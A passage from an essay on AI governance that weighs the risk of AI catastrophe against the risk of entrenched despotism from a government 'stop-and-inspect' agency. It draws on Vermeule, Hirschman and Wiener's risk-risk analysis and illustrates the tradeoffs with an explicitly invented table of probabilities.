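The **jeopardy** objection is that a precaution reduces one risk by increasing another. Hamilton's complaint about waiting for an invasion is an example. James Madison argued more generally in *Federalist 41* that any power to do good involves discretion that officials can abuse. Vermeule concludes that the optimal level of abuse is above zero. In *Kelo* (2005), the US Supreme Court let a city take private homes for a redevelopment project, although critics feared that commercial interests would exploit such a power. The Court quoted an early justice, James Iredell, who observed that the same fear would rule out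 taxation, since a legislature could always set a ruinous rate.

The argument is persuasive about ordinary abuses of the stop-and-inspect power. If the agency occasionally delayed a training run out of spite, a company would lose money, and the public might reasonably accept that to prevent an AI catastrophe. The argument is harder to apply to entrenched despotism, because a country could not correct it the way voters or courts can correct a government that goes too far in collecting taxes or taking property, which governments do again and again. The legislature therefore cannot settle on a moderate amount of despotism and can only accept some probability that it will happen. The jeopardy argument then depends on whether the reduction in AI risk justifies accepting that probability.

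A precaution is perverse if it increases the risk it is supposed to reduce. Vermeule's leading example is *Federalist 8*. He notes that calling a precaution perverse is especially useful when a society treats some value as sacred, because the critic can attack the precaution in that value's name. *Federalist 20* argues more generally that tyranny has perhaps grown more often from powers seized in an emergency under a weak constitution than from the full use of large constitutional powers.

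Applied to AI, the argument is that refusing governments modest powers now leads to harsher emergency powers later. After an accident, the public demands action, and ministers take and keep broader powers than a legislature would have granted in calmer times.

Eric Posner and Vermeule describe a similar mechanism in "Tyrannophobia" (2012). Elaborate checks on an elected president can make necessary reforms impossible to pass. In a crisis the public may then accept a dictator who promises to remove the obstacles, so precautions against dictatorship can help to cause it. Some evidence comes from Latin America, where presidential systems have often collapsed. José Antonio Cheibub disputes this inference, arguing that already unstable countries were more likely to adopt presidential systems. Vermeule also cites research by Tom Ginsburg, James Melton and Zachary Elkins, which suggests a roughly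 one-in-eight chance that term limits increase the risk of a coup by the executive, so on that estimate term limits usually do not backfire this way.

Vermeule concedes that the comparative evidence is uncertain, and none of it concerns AI. The June order fits only the first half of the story, because the government soon lifted the controls. A modest agency could also plausibly make harsh emergency rule more likely, because it would leave a future emergency government with trained inspectors and a list of every large data centre. Whether refusing the power makes such rule more or less likely depends on which effect is larger, and the historical cases are too different to show that.

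Safeguards can also backfire. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman has proposed that emergency powers should lapse unless increasingly large majorities in Congress renew them. Vermeule replies that legislators who know the next vote will be harder to win may grant the powers more freely the first time. A legislature that gave the agency only temporary authority would have to account for the same reaction.

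*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, an online forum post, uses four short fictional stories to make the converse claim that regulating AI could increase the danger from AI itself. In the first, a researcher is worried about a new model's possible capabilities, but an outdated law makes her spend her time on its weakness at recognising certain faces. In the second, a regulator approves huge computing requests from defence contractors and well-connected firms but refuses a small group that wants to run a harmless safety experiment. In the third, a strict American ban drives research abroad, and within one to four years the same technology exists in countries less concerned about safety. In the fourth, licensing rules eliminate openly available models, and three companies gain so much power that they effectively govern the country.

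The post offers these stories as illustrations, and some contradict each other. Its author does not expect all of them to come true but thinks heavy regulation would probably set off more than one of the dynamics they describe. The story about research moving abroad applies most directly to a halt order, which has no force outside the country that issues it. The story about outdated rules applies less well, because inspectors who can halt a run need not work from a fixed list of model defects. The monopoly story is awkward for both sides, since it ends in something close to entrenched despotism with companies as the rulers. But the stop-and-inspect power covers only large data centres, so it would not push out small developers as a general licensing law might.

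In a 1928 dissent, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes answered Marshall's remark about taxation by writing that the power to tax "is not the power to destroy while this Court sits". Judges could strike down destructive taxes one at a time, so they didn't need a blanket rule against them. Similarly, a legislature could create the stop-and-inspect power and let companies challenge bad orders in court after they are issued.

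Anthropic's challenge to its supply chain designation, still open months later, shows how slow and uncertain such cases can be. A developer that won after six months would still have lost six months of training while its rivals continued. Holmes's argument also assumes that the court can still function. Vermeule retells Plutarch's story of the Roman consul Publicola, who allowed anyone to kill a would-be tyrant without trial, provided the killer could later prove that the victim had sought tyranny. Publicola's reason was that the tyrant might otherwise become too powerful to bring to court. Few people would now accept that remedy, but a ruler could still become too powerful for the courts to restrain.

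Courts could still help earlier. A government that used the agency to build a despotism would probably begin with individual orders against particular companies. If judges remained independent and acted quickly, they could stop those orders before anyone became too powerful for the courts to restrain. Ackerman doubts they would act in time, because he thinks courts usually wait too long to intervene against the executive.

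### The mature position

None of the four objections shows that precautions against government are always mistaken. Vermeule uses them to argue for what Hirschman called the "mature position". It holds that action and inaction both carry risks, which people should identify, assess and guard against as far as possible. It also holds that nobody can know the bad consequences of either with certainty, so the worst outcome does not always happen. Vermeule therefore recommends optimal rather than maximal precautions, borrowing a formula for this aim from Jonathan Wiener. He also rejects designing a constitution around its worst case alone, because the precautions may have worst cases of their own.

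He finds the idea in early American writers. Story, in his *Commentaries on the Constitution* (1833), considered the power to raise armies indispensable to the power to declare war. He admitted that standing armies might endanger the state but thought that not having them might endanger it too. He concluded that the true course was to "check the undue exercise of the power, not to withhold it". For frontier AI, this would mean creating the agency and restraining its use of the stop-and-inspect power.

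Story's rule goes further than the mature position, however. Hirschman's two points would allow a legislature that had weighed all the risks to withhold a power, whereas Story's rule has already decided in favour of granting it. The rule also depends on checks that work, and Hamilton's argument about parchment casts doubt on whether they do. Madison's answer was to give officials a personal interest in enforcing the limits on one another. For the agency, this might mean a legislative committee whose members would gain influence by exposing a bad halt order.

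Brutus had a fallback that sounds much like Story's rule. In *Brutus IX* he wrote that if standing armies generally destroy liberty, the legislature should have no power to keep them, or only a power so restricted that the people are secure against the danger. But when no restriction is good enough, Story would still grant the power, while Brutus would withhold it. A legislature that expects future ministers to ignore the courts has to choose between these two positions.

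Vermeule acknowledges that the mature position may seem banal, since few people object in principle to considering all the risks. He thinks it is useful mainly for exposing arguments that mention only one danger. It does not dictate a result or require anyone to put a price on liberty. Voters may even choose a less than optimal precaution, as long as they understand what they are doing.

In *A Fox in the Hedges*, a review of Vermeule's book, the law professor Jonathan Turley (2015) complains that Vermeule neither defines the risks clearly nor explains how much weight each should have, so neutral-sounding language about risk can conceal the writer's own preferences. He argues that if the concentration of power is an existential threat to a constitutional system, a flexible balancing approach hardly looks optimal. He also points out that Hirschman described futility, jeopardy and perversity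 as stock rhetoric against reform, which often treats what is possible as if it were likely. Turley admits that Hirschman acknowledged any group could use these arguments, not only reactionaries.

Turley is right that listing the risks on both sides does not weigh them. His criticism applies strongly to perversity arguments about AI, which are easy to invent and hard to check. A legislature should ask for evidence at each step of such an argument, whether the predicted outcome is despotism or a rogue AI system. But his suggestion that some risks are existential does not justify taking precautions only against the state, because an AI catastrophe would also be existential.

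### Whether a one-sided rule can correct for bias

The strongest argument against the mature position is that real officials cannot weigh every risk, even though doing so would be ideal. Vermeule attributes this argument to the legal scholar David Dana. Regulators tend to give too little weight to things they cannot measure and too much to costs that are certain. They may be too optimistic about catastrophes, and the industries they regulate put pressure on them. If these errors usually lead to too little regulation, a precautionary rule may produce better decisions than trying to weigh every risk. Philosophers call this an indirect or second-order argument because the rule is justified by its effects on fallible decision-makers.

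The argument sounds plausible for frontier AI, because officials can see the losses from halting a training run but not a catastrophe that halting averted. Officials who respond to figures will therefore halt too few runs. A rule that favoured halting in doubtful cases would lead them to halt more.

Vermeule replies, as Sunstein did to a similar argument, that the biases affect both sides. Officials who are too optimistic about AI may be too optimistic about their own regulations as well. If they neglect values that are hard to measure, they may neglect the freedom that a badly used halt order destroys. Other biases favour intervention, such as the tendency to give vivid stories more weight than dull statistics. Elsewhere he describes "libertarian panics", in which the public becomes irrationally convinced that justified security measures are an attack on liberty. Judges can panic too, if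 memories of past abuses make them so afraid of overreacting that they block reasonable measures.

The title "Tyrannophobia" refers to a related claim, that Americans repeatedly go through periods of widespread anxiety about despotism. In 2012 Vermeule still listed whether this claim was historically accurate as a question for research. Even if it is accurate, the frequency of the fear is not evidence that it is irrational, because people can be right to fear despotism.

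Vermeule does not rule out Dana's conclusion. A fair survey of all the biases might show that a precautionary rule works best in some area, but listing only the biases that point in one direction cannot establish this. For frontier AI, the survey would have to show which way legislators and regulators err.

### When the people weighing the risks would gain the power

Vermeule's reply works better against errors of reasoning, which can go either way, than against self-interest. Ministers gain inspectors, information and authority over companies if they overestimate the danger from AI, but not if they overestimate the danger that ministers will abuse their powers. If ministers weigh the two dangers, their mistakes will probably tend to favour granting the power, even if their reasoning is no worse than anyone else's.

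American courts disqualify judges who have a financial stake in a case without requiring proof that the stake affected the decision, because such proof is seldom available. Vermeule presents this as a precautionary rule. By analogy, the agency should not decide whether AI has become dangerous enough to justify expanding the agency's powers. Courts have been much less strict with government agencies than with judges. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the Supreme Court allowed a medical board to investigate a doctor and then judge the case, and left it to the doctor to show actual bias.

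Hamilton came close to the same problem in *Federalist 25* when he asked, "Who shall judge of the continuance of the danger?" He answered that the national government must, so a ban on peacetime armies would be worthless. He added that if the executive and legislature conspired to seize power, they could easily invent a threat to justify keeping troops. The ease of inventing a threat shows why a ban might fail, but it is also a reason to be careful about granting the power. An invented AI threat might be harder for outsiders to disprove than an invented invasion, because the evidence would come from secret tests of models that few people can examine.

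Vermeule could reply that self-interest operates on both sides, since companies profit from a weak agency and lobby. He introduces a paper by the economist Edward Glaeser that describes a trade-off between "subversion", in which private companies capture policy, and "political favoritism", in which leaders use it for their own ends. But these interests belong to different people, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. Before the legislature creates the agency, lobbying by companies may well be the stronger influence. Afterwards, the agency and its ministers will have more influence, along with inside knowledge that the legislature lacks. If so, a fixed rule in favour of either side would be wrong at one of these stages.

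The mature position can accommodate this, because Vermeule leaves open which institution should do the weighing. A legislature could assign that task to a body that would neither exercise the stop-and-inspect power nor be subject to it. Such a body would be hard to find, because in many countries ministers control the legislative majority, and outsiders depend on companies and agencies for information. Even METR's researchers could examine only the subjects that their agreement with OpenAI covered.

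Hamilton also warned that people are most at risk when the people they suspect least are able to injure their rights. He was arguing that the national government should control the army because Americans would watch it more suspiciously than they watched their own states. By the same reasoning, a technical agency with a good safety record might need closer scrutiny than an unpopular ministry. If no disinterested body can provide that scrutiny, a presumption against letting officials expand their own powers is defensible even on Vermeule's terms, because the bias it corrects is mostly in one direction. That presumption would not settle whether to create the agency in the first place, because the companies that oppose it also have an interest in the answer.

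## Weighing one catastrophic risk against another

If the legislature does find a body with no stake in the agency and asks it to weigh AI catastrophe against entrenched despotism, that body would need a method. The best-known one comes from *Risk versus Risk* (1995), by John Graham and Jonathan Wiener, two specialists in health and environmental policy. The book collects cases in which protective measures caused new harm, such as air pollution controls that generate hazardous solid waste. The terms "target risk" and "countervailing risk" come from Graham and Wiener.

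Wiener (1998), in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, explains the idea through medicine, where "iatrogenic" means caused by the treatment. A study of more than 30,000 hospital records in New York State found that care caused an injury in 3.7% of hospital stays, and that 72.3% of those injuries involved no physician error. Wiener infers that side effects come mostly from how institutions work and rarely from individual failings. This fits part of the danger from the stop-and-inspect power, since even well-meaning inspectors would gather information that a later minister could misuse. But an ambitious minister, unlike an infection, would look for gaps in the safeguards, so an agency's past behaviour is a weaker guide to its future side effects than a hospital's records are.

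### The steps of the method

Analysts begin by naming the target risk, here AI catastrophe, and then list the countervailing risks that reducing it could create. No list can be complete. Wiener proposes that they stop when the burden of studying one more side effect would outweigh the harm of overlooking it. He admits that this is circular, since they cannot know how much harm an oversight would do until they have studied the side effect, and he leaves the stopping point to judgment.

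They then sort the countervailing risks into four types, according to whether the new danger is of the same kind as the old one and whether it falls on the same people. *What's the Risk in Risk?* (Esty, 1996), a review of the book, describes the four types.

| Type | Kind of danger | People affected | Possible case for the stop-and-inspect power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk offset | Same | Same | A company splits a large run among data centres too small for inspection |
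| Risk substitution | Different | Same | Ministers use the agency to make themselves irremovable |
| Risk transfer | Same | Different | A halted run moves to a country with weaker rules |
| Risk transformation | Different | Different | A foreign ruler copies the statute to control his own country's AI companies |

Graham and Wiener devised these types for hazards such as pesticides and car exhaust, and they fit global dangers less well. A training run that moves abroad could still endanger people at home, so the transfer is partly an offset. A despotism that lasts for generations would mostly harm people not yet born, so it is partly a transformation.

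Still, the sorting helps show which dangers an agency will probably neglect. Graham and Wiener found that regulators tend to overlook harms outside their mandate, especially harms to people with no influence over them. An agency that the public judges by the number of AI accidents has little reason to study its own contribution to despotism, and a despot's future subjects cannot lobby the agency.

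Wiener's remedy is a "primary risk manager" who would coordinate across the whole government, much as a family doctor keeps track of what the specialists prescribe. Esty criticises Graham and Wiener for stopping short of a central "physician king" with the power to settle every tradeoff. He prefers Stephen Breyer's proposal for a small expert group in the White House with authority over the agencies. Esty's argument is reasonable for pesticides. But when the countervailing risk is despotism, a group that answers to the president and can overrule every agency would add to that risk, so Graham and Wiener's reluctance looks wise.

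Wiener (2020), in *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, lists the attributes that matter in comparing risks as probability, severity, the number of people affected, uncertainty, type of impact, timing and fairness of distribution. There is no formula for combining them, and ranking the two catastrophes by a different attribute can easily reverse their order. For example, an AI catastrophe that killed ten million people would be more sudden than a despotism over a billion, but it would affect far fewer people and might be over sooner.

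The type of impact can matter even when everyone affected dies. Wiener cites research in which people said they preferred death from an acute injury to death from cancer by a factor of about two. Someone who counts despotism as twice or half as bad as an AI catastrophe is therefore weighting harms by type, as people already do with more familiar harms.

Car airbags show why it matters who is harmed and who benefits. By 1997, passenger-side airbags in the United States had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children. That is a net gain in lives, but Wiener gives extra weight to the children, who had no choice and no political voice, whereas many of the adults saved had not fastened their seat belts. The same applies to AI. People in countries that build no frontier models had no say in whether companies train them, and dissidents would probably be the first to suffer if the agency became a tool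 of repression.

Engineers could reduce the airbag problem by making the bags less powerful, which would save some children but lose some adults. Wiener describes this as a move along a frontier, where more protection against one risk means less against the other. A "smart" airbag that adjusts to the person in the seat is a risk-superior move, one that shifts the frontier outward and saves more children and more adults. Wiener's main historical example is surgery. In the mid-1800s, between 25% and 60% of civilian amputations in Great Britain ended in death from infection, so a patient with gangrene had to choose between leaving it untreated and risking a fatal infection from surgery. In one hospital, deaths from these infections fell from 45% to 15% after Joseph Lister introduced antiseptics. The antiseptics damaged patients' tissue, so surgeons later turned to sterilising their instruments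 in advance. Wiener expects a new tradeoff to appear after each improvement.

His rule for choosing among the available options is to maximise

ΔTR − ΔCR,

where ΔTR is the fall in the target risk and ΔCR is the rise in the countervailing risk. He sets this against two common pieces of advice. "Do no harm" would forbid any measure with a side effect, even one that saved many more lives than it cost. The political scientist Charles Lindblom advised agencies to ignore many side effects and leave them to other agencies, but Wiener replies that some people have no agency to look after them. He also thinks it is too weak to require only that a measure do more good than harm, because several options may pass that test and one of them will be better than the rest. A fuller version of the rule also subtracts social costs, such as money or useful products that people have to give up.

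### Four options with invented numbers

The legislature has four options. It could create no power, a stop-and-inspect power without safeguards, or the same power with safeguards, such as halt orders that lapse unless a court renews them. Or it could allow only narrow verification, where inspectors would check whether a company's statements about its training runs are true and publish the result, but could not halt anything. Every number below is invented, and all the probabilities cover the same period.

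| Option | Chance of AI catastrophe | Chance of entrenched despotism | Total if equally bad | Total if despotism counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No power | 5% | 2% | 7 | 9 |
| Bare power | 3% | 3% | 6 | 9 |
| Power with safeguards | 3.5% | 2.2% | 5.7 | 7.9 |
| Narrow verification only | 4% | 1.9% | 5.9 | 7.8 |

Each total measures expected harm, with one percentage point of AI catastrophe risk counting as one, so lower is better. If AI catastrophe and despotism are equally bad, the bare power lowers the AI risk by 2 points and raises the despotism risk by 1, for a net gain of 1. The power with safeguards lowers the AI risk by 1.5 points and raises the despotism risk by 0.2, for a net gain of 1.3. Narrow verification lowers the AI risk by 1 point and the despotism risk by 0.1, for a net gain of 1.1. Under Wiener's rule, the best choice is therefore the power with safeguards. The bare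 power is the worst of the three new measures, although it still does more good than harm.

If despotism counts double, a loss of 2 points cancels the bare power's gain of 2, so adopting it is no better than doing nothing. Narrow verification ranks first with a net gain of 1.2, just above the safeguarded power's 1.1.

Legislators can vote for the same bill without agreeing on exactly how bad despotism is compared with an AI catastrophe, as long as their weights fall within the same range. With these numbers, the bare power is best for anyone who thinks despotism is less than five-eighths as bad. The safeguarded power is best from there up to about one and two-thirds times as bad, and narrow verification is best beyond that.

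Narrow verification lowers both risks, so it is better than creating no power, however the two catastrophes are weighted. Even someone who thought despotism a hundred times worse than an AI catastrophe should prefer it to doing nothing. It is the only risk-superior move in the table. Legislators can agree on a risk-superior move without ranking the catastrophes, but they would still have to decide whether to allow halt orders as well.

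The result depends heavily on the figure of 1.9%, which assumes that published checks would make it harder for a government to train a surveillance model in secret and would reduce the demand for harsh emergency powers after an accident. Someone else might think that any inspectorate gives ministers a little more control. If the figure were 2.1%, narrow verification would no longer be risk-superior, and a person who thought despotism more than ten times as bad would reject it. No one can estimate the risk anywhere near precisely enough to tell 1.9% from 2.1%.

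### The estimates that exist

Real estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe differ by much more than the gaps between the four options. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. The averages were higher, at about 14% to 19%, because a minority gave very high figures.

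In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median "superforecaster", someone with a record of accurate shorter-term predictions, gave a 2.13% chance. Neither figure covers a permanent loss of control in which few people die. The survey and the tournament also predate the AI agents of 2026, so they cannot reflect events like the attack on Hugging Face.

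This disagreement is large enough to change the choice in the example, so legislators with the same values could vote for opposite bills because they trust different forecasters. Suppose the options cut the chance of AI catastrophe by the same proportions as in the table (40% for the bare power, 30% with safeguards and 20% for narrow verification), the despotism figures stay the same, and the two outcomes are equally bad. Starting from the superforecasters' 2.13%, narrow verification has the lowest total, at 3.6, and the bare power is worse than doing nothing, at 4.3 against 4.1. Starting from the experts' 12%, the bare power is best, at 10.2, and narrow verification is the weakest of the three measures, at 11.5.

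A more recent paper does at least model how policy could change the chance of catastrophe. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) considers a company that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers, under a regulator who wants to minimise that chance. At full speed the company uses 50% for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. Gan sets the chance of catastrophe at full speed to 75% in one version of the model and 25% in another. When some of the customers' share goes to safety research instead, mostly early on, the chance falls to 51% in the first version and 14% in the second.

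That is a cut of about a third in one case and 44% in the other, close to the 40% that the invented table assumes for the bare power. But the similarity is not evidence for the table. Gan describes the results as a scenario built from risk judgments and says they are not estimated probabilities. The model covers only a permanent loss of human control, not misuse by people. Its regulator also commits to a plan that the company follows, and cannot become a despot.

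Estimates of despotism have the opposite weakness, since there is plenty of data but it measures the wrong quantity. The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg scores how democratic countries are. Its *Democracy Report 2025* counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies at the end of 2024, with 72% of the world's population living under autocratic rule. These figures make a loss of democracy look common, but they do not measure how often the loss is permanent, which is what makes entrenched despotism comparable to an AI catastrophe. A count of present-day autocracies therefore cannot justify a 2% estimate for entrenched despotism.

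Direct estimates are rare. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan guessed that a totalitarian world government had a 5% chance of arising within the next thousand years and lasting for a thousand more. If screening embryos for personality traits became cheap and accurate, he put the chance at 3% if parents remained free to choose and 10% if governments regulated the technology extensively. The example needs this kind of comparison, between the chance of despotism with and without a state power over a technology. But these are one person's guesses about another technology, over a period far longer than any legislature plans for.

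None of these sources measures how much an oversight power would change the chance of AI catastrophe or of despotism. The surveys and the tournament did not cover that question, V-Dem scores countries rather than statutes, and Gan assumes much of the answer. Yet Wiener's rule depends only on those changes. If the bare power lowers the chance of AI catastrophe by 2 percentage points and raises the chance of despotism by 1, the net gain is the same whether the starting chances are 5% and 2% or 50% and 20%. The legislature has no good estimates of the starting chances or of the power's effects, but it would need only the effects to apply the rule.

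In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) find that frontier AI has the problem Stone saw in new technologies generally, which is that nobody can be sure of having listed all the outcomes. A regulator who worries that a new drug will damage the liver knows what liver damage looks like and only has to find out how often the drug causes it. With frontier AI, some of the outcomes are not defined clearly enough to be given probabilities. People also tend to assume that the worst event they have seen is the worst that can happen.

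Carpenter and colleagues propose that one team write detailed stories of catastrophes and another, made up of insurance underwriters, assign probabilities and losses to them. The teams would stay independent and repeat the exercise. The model is an existing American programme in which insurers must estimate their losses from imaginary terrorist attacks. One scenario has a car bomb spreading radioactive caesium over Atlanta on a Tuesday morning, and it specifies the street corner and the wind direction. Carpenter and colleagues think the method would reduce complacency by bringing new dangers to light. They think it would also restrain panic, because a story with every step spelled out is easier to recognise as implausible.

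The method could be used for both columns of the table. One team could write about a model that escapes its developers, and another about a minister who halts the training runs of every company that refuses him. But insurers in the Atlanta exercise estimate the losses from a given attack, whereas the legislature mostly lacks the probabilities. Underwriters also have a reason to be accurate because their firms must pay if they are wrong. That incentive would be weakest for the worst outcomes, because insurers would not pay claims after human extinction or to the opponents of a despot who controls the courts.

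### Side benefits

The legal scholars Rascoff and Revesz, in *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis* (2002), object that the method counts only the harmful side effects of a measure, which biases it against regulation. Regulations can also reduce risks they weren't aimed at. Stricter limits on carbon monoxide from cars were meant to clean the air, but they also prevented many deaths from accidental poisoning and suicide. Similarly, aspirin began as a painkiller and now protects people from heart attacks.

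They argue that government procedure strengthens the bias. Agencies tend to ignore side effects, both harmful and beneficial, and the White House reviewers and courts that check their work pay more attention to the harms. A similar bias could affect the stop-and-inspect power. A company that challenged a halt order would tell the judge about every harm the order had caused, and nobody would have a reason to sue over the benefits.

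*Co-Benefits and Regulatory Impact Analysis* (Aldy, Kotchen and colleagues, 2020) examines every major rule that the US Environmental Protection Agency issued under the Clean Air Act between 1997 and 2019. For nearly half of these rules, the calculated benefits exceeded the costs only when side benefits were counted.

Wiener replied in 2020 that the book had already said a full analysis should include side benefits as well as harms, and that Revesz had later developed the point in greater detail with Michael Livermore. He also describes a risk-superior move as one that can turn a countervailing harm into an added benefit. This is a fair defence of the book, but the objection still applies to the 1998 formula. The formula has a term for the fall in the target risk and a term for the rise in the countervailing risk, and Wiener says to read both as absolute values. Narrow verification lowers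 the chance of despotism by 0.1 points. Read literally, the instruction would have us subtract that 0.1 from the gain of 1 point and get 0.9, when the correct figure is 1.1. The formula works if a fall in the countervailing risk counts as negative, and any other side benefit needs its own term.

The stop-and-inspect power could have large side benefits. Inspectors might find that a data centre's security was so poor that criminals could steal the model, or that a company was training a system to help its own executives, or a friendly general, seize power. In the second case the agency would have prevented a despotism, so a table that records only what ministers might do with the agency would overstate the danger. A careful analyst would subtract such cases from the despotism column, but should also count the medical discoveries that a halted model might have made, or the table will be biased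 in the agency's favour.

### The dispute over solar geoengineering

The countervailing risks of arsenic rules and airbags are serious but limited. The closest parallel to the AI case is solar geoengineering, because there the remedy could itself be catastrophic. It would cool the planet by reflecting a little sunlight back into space, for instance by spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere. This might prevent some of the worst effects of climate change, but it might also disturb rainfall over whole continents, and if governments stopped it suddenly, the warming it had masked would return quickly.

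Some researchers propose using risk-risk analysis to decide whether to develop geoengineering. *Reconstructing Risk–Risk Analysis to Support Effective Governance of High-Risk Climate Interventions*, an article in the European Journal of Risk Regulation, is a strong attack on this proposal. According to the article, most appeals to risk-risk analysis in the debate are rhetorical and serve mainly to argue for more research on geoengineering. The article also faults the leading proposal for carrying out the analysis because it treats the two sides inconsistently, plays down how different responses affect one another, and ignores other exceptional responses. The likely result is excessive reliance on geoengineering rather than a risk-superior path.

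Much of this criticism also applies to the four-option example. The table contains only options that involve one agency and leaves out an international agreement to limit training runs, public money for safety research, and the change in a company's use of computing power that Gan models. Any of these might lower both risks. A short list of options can make its best entry look like the best policy, when it may only be the best of those listed.

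The complaint about interactions is just as relevant. The table treats the two catastrophes as separate columns and adds them up, but each can affect the other. A serious AI accident could lead to the emergency powers a despot needs. A despot who controlled all the frontier companies might take reckless risks with AI because nobody could object. Preventing either catastrophe therefore helps to prevent the other. But a government that felt safe because it had an agency might spend less on other protections, much as the critics of geoengineering in the article fear that it would lead countries to cut emissions more slowly.

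A defender of the method can accept all of this and still ask what would replace it. Wiener wrote in 1998 that "not to compare is to compare arbitrarily", and in 2020 he applied the point to existential risks. He thinks the case for precaution is strongest for these risks, because nobody could learn from experiencing one. But he adds that the precautions may bring "catastrophe–catastrophe trade-offs", which people must still assess.

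The article calls instead for a "genuinely precautionary" approach that supports action against worst-case outcomes and reflects an ethics of care. That approach is less helpful when the remedy also has a worst case, because Sunstein's objection to the strong principle then applies. The article's criticism of how people use risk-risk analysis is more convincing than its case for doing without it. It accepts that the method could improve, and the improvements are fairly clear. Analysts should search for options outside the original proposal, describe how the risks affect each other, and disclose the weights they used.

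### Inflated estimates

Regulators often assume the worst when evidence is thin. In testing chemicals, for example, they may use results from the most sensitive animal species. Adam Finkel defended this practice, arguing that it makes regulators less likely to underestimate a danger. Wiener replies that it can increase the total risk if the higher estimate leads to stricter regulation and that regulation has dangerous side effects.

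Suppose the true chance of AI catastrophe without the agency is 5%, as in the table, but officials use the experts' 12% to be safe. The calculation then favours the bare power, with a total of 10.2 against 10.6 for the safeguarded one. Their caution about only one danger leads the officials to drop the safeguards, which raises the real total from 5.7 to 6.

Exaggerating the chance of despotism can do the same damage. If civil liberties groups double every figure in that column, narrow verification has the lowest total, even though the safeguarded power is better with the true figures and equal weights. Doubling the chance of despotism changes the totals exactly as declaring it twice as bad would. Someone who values liberty more than others do can therefore build that preference into the probabilities, where it looks like a finding of fact. The legislature should ask for the probability and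 the weight separately, because experts may be able to help with the probability but have no special authority over the weight.

An obvious reply to Wiener is to assume the worst about both risks. Doubling every figure in the table would not change the order of the options. Wiener accepts that assuming the worst about both would be better than the usual practice, which Howard Margolis described as a double standard. Regulators assume the worst about the target risk whenever there is doubt, but count a countervailing risk only when the evidence for it is hard to dispute. Wiener would still rather avoid exaggeration altogether, because two inflated estimates are unlikely to be wrong by the same factor and may also alarm the public.

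The double standard would be especially harmful here because the evidence for the two catastrophes takes different forms. Companies and evaluators can test a model for dangerous abilities, score it and repeat the test next year. Nobody can test whether a future government would abuse the agency, so an analyst who demanded hard evidence for every countervailing risk would enter zero for despotism. The bare power would then win, at 3 against 3.5 for the safeguarded version. An honest analyst would give a range instead. If the range is wide enough to allow any ranking of the four options, Wiener's rule cannot choose among them.

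## Choosing by the worst case when probabilities are unknown

When the estimates are too wide for Wiener's rule, a legislature can use decision rules that need no probabilities. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* separates three states of knowledge. Under risk, people know the possible outcomes and the probability of each. Under uncertainty, they know the possible outcomes but have only partial or imprecise probabilities, or none. Under ignorance, they do not know all the possible outcomes. Maximin and minimax regret are rules for uncertainty.

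Maximin, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, requires only a ranking of the outcomes. Suppose one option yields either 7 or 6, and another yields either 15 or 5. Maximin favours the first, because 6 is better than 5. This means giving up a possible 15 to avoid being one unit worse off, which would be absurd if the chance of the 15 were 99%. It would make more sense if 6 were just enough to live on and 5 were not.

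Minimax regret instead measures how far each option falls short of the best one available, for each way the world might be. This shortfall is the option's regret, and one chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. Because regret is calculated by subtraction, someone has to put numbers on the outcomes rather than just rank them.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson showed in 1997 how the two rules can conflict. A lake is dying, and people could treat it with iron acetate. Some scientists think the treatment will save the lake, others think the lake will recover anyway, and others think it will die whatever anyone does. Hansson assigns −12 to the death of the lake and −5 to the harm to land animals that drink the treated water. The worst result of treatment is a dead lake and sick animals, at −17, and the worst result of doing nothing is a dead lake, at −12, so maximin favours doing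 nothing. But the maximum regret from treatment is 5, for harming the animals needlessly. The maximum regret from doing nothing is 7, the difference between a dead lake and a saved lake with sick animals, so minimax regret favours treatment.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chisholm and Clarke think minimax regret is the better interpretation of precaution because it gives some weight to forgone benefits. Hansson defends maximin because he thinks precaution means avoiding bad outcomes, above all the worst ones. Like the treatment, an AI agency might do harm and fail to prevent the disaster.

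### When the worst case should decide

Few people defend maximin as a rule for all choices, so its supporters try to say when it applies. Sunstein, a prominent critic of the strong precautionary principle, offered a narrower principle in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). Besides discussing irreversible harm and the value of keeping options open, the article sets out the Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, which holds that when catastrophe is possible, special precautions against the worst case make sense even if regulators cannot reliably judge how likely it is.

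He gives three grounds for it. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a truly catastrophic loss. Politicians put off precautions that have immediate costs but benefits only in the distant future. Regulators sometimes face uncertainty, meaning they have no probabilities from which to calculate an expected value.

All three grounds are convincing for AI catastrophe, but they are about as convincing for entrenched despotism. Voters who underrate a small chance of human extinction probably also underrate a small chance of permanent dictatorship. A halt order costs a company money now but may prevent a disaster years later, just as requiring a judge's approval for every halt order slows the agency now but may prevent a despotism decades later. Nobody has good probabilities for either outcome. A legislature that took special precautions against both would face the conflict that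 Sunstein himself found in the strong principle.

Lauren Hartzell-Nichols uses the same name for a principle with eight conditions, covering what counts as a catastrophe, how much people must know about the threat, and which precautions are appropriate. The conditions on precautions matter most here because a measure that might itself cause a catastrophe is at best a doubtful precaution.

Gardiner took his conditions for maximin from the political philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls imagined people choosing the basic principles of their society without knowing what place they would have in it. He agreed that maximin is usually a poor rule, but thought these people would be right to choose by the worst position. *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change* (Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter, 2024) gives three reasons why. The people choosing have no idea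 how likely they are to end up at the bottom. The bottom position is acceptable under Rawls's principles of justice but could be intolerable under utilitarianism, the alternative he considered. Finally, the people choosing cannot change their minds later.

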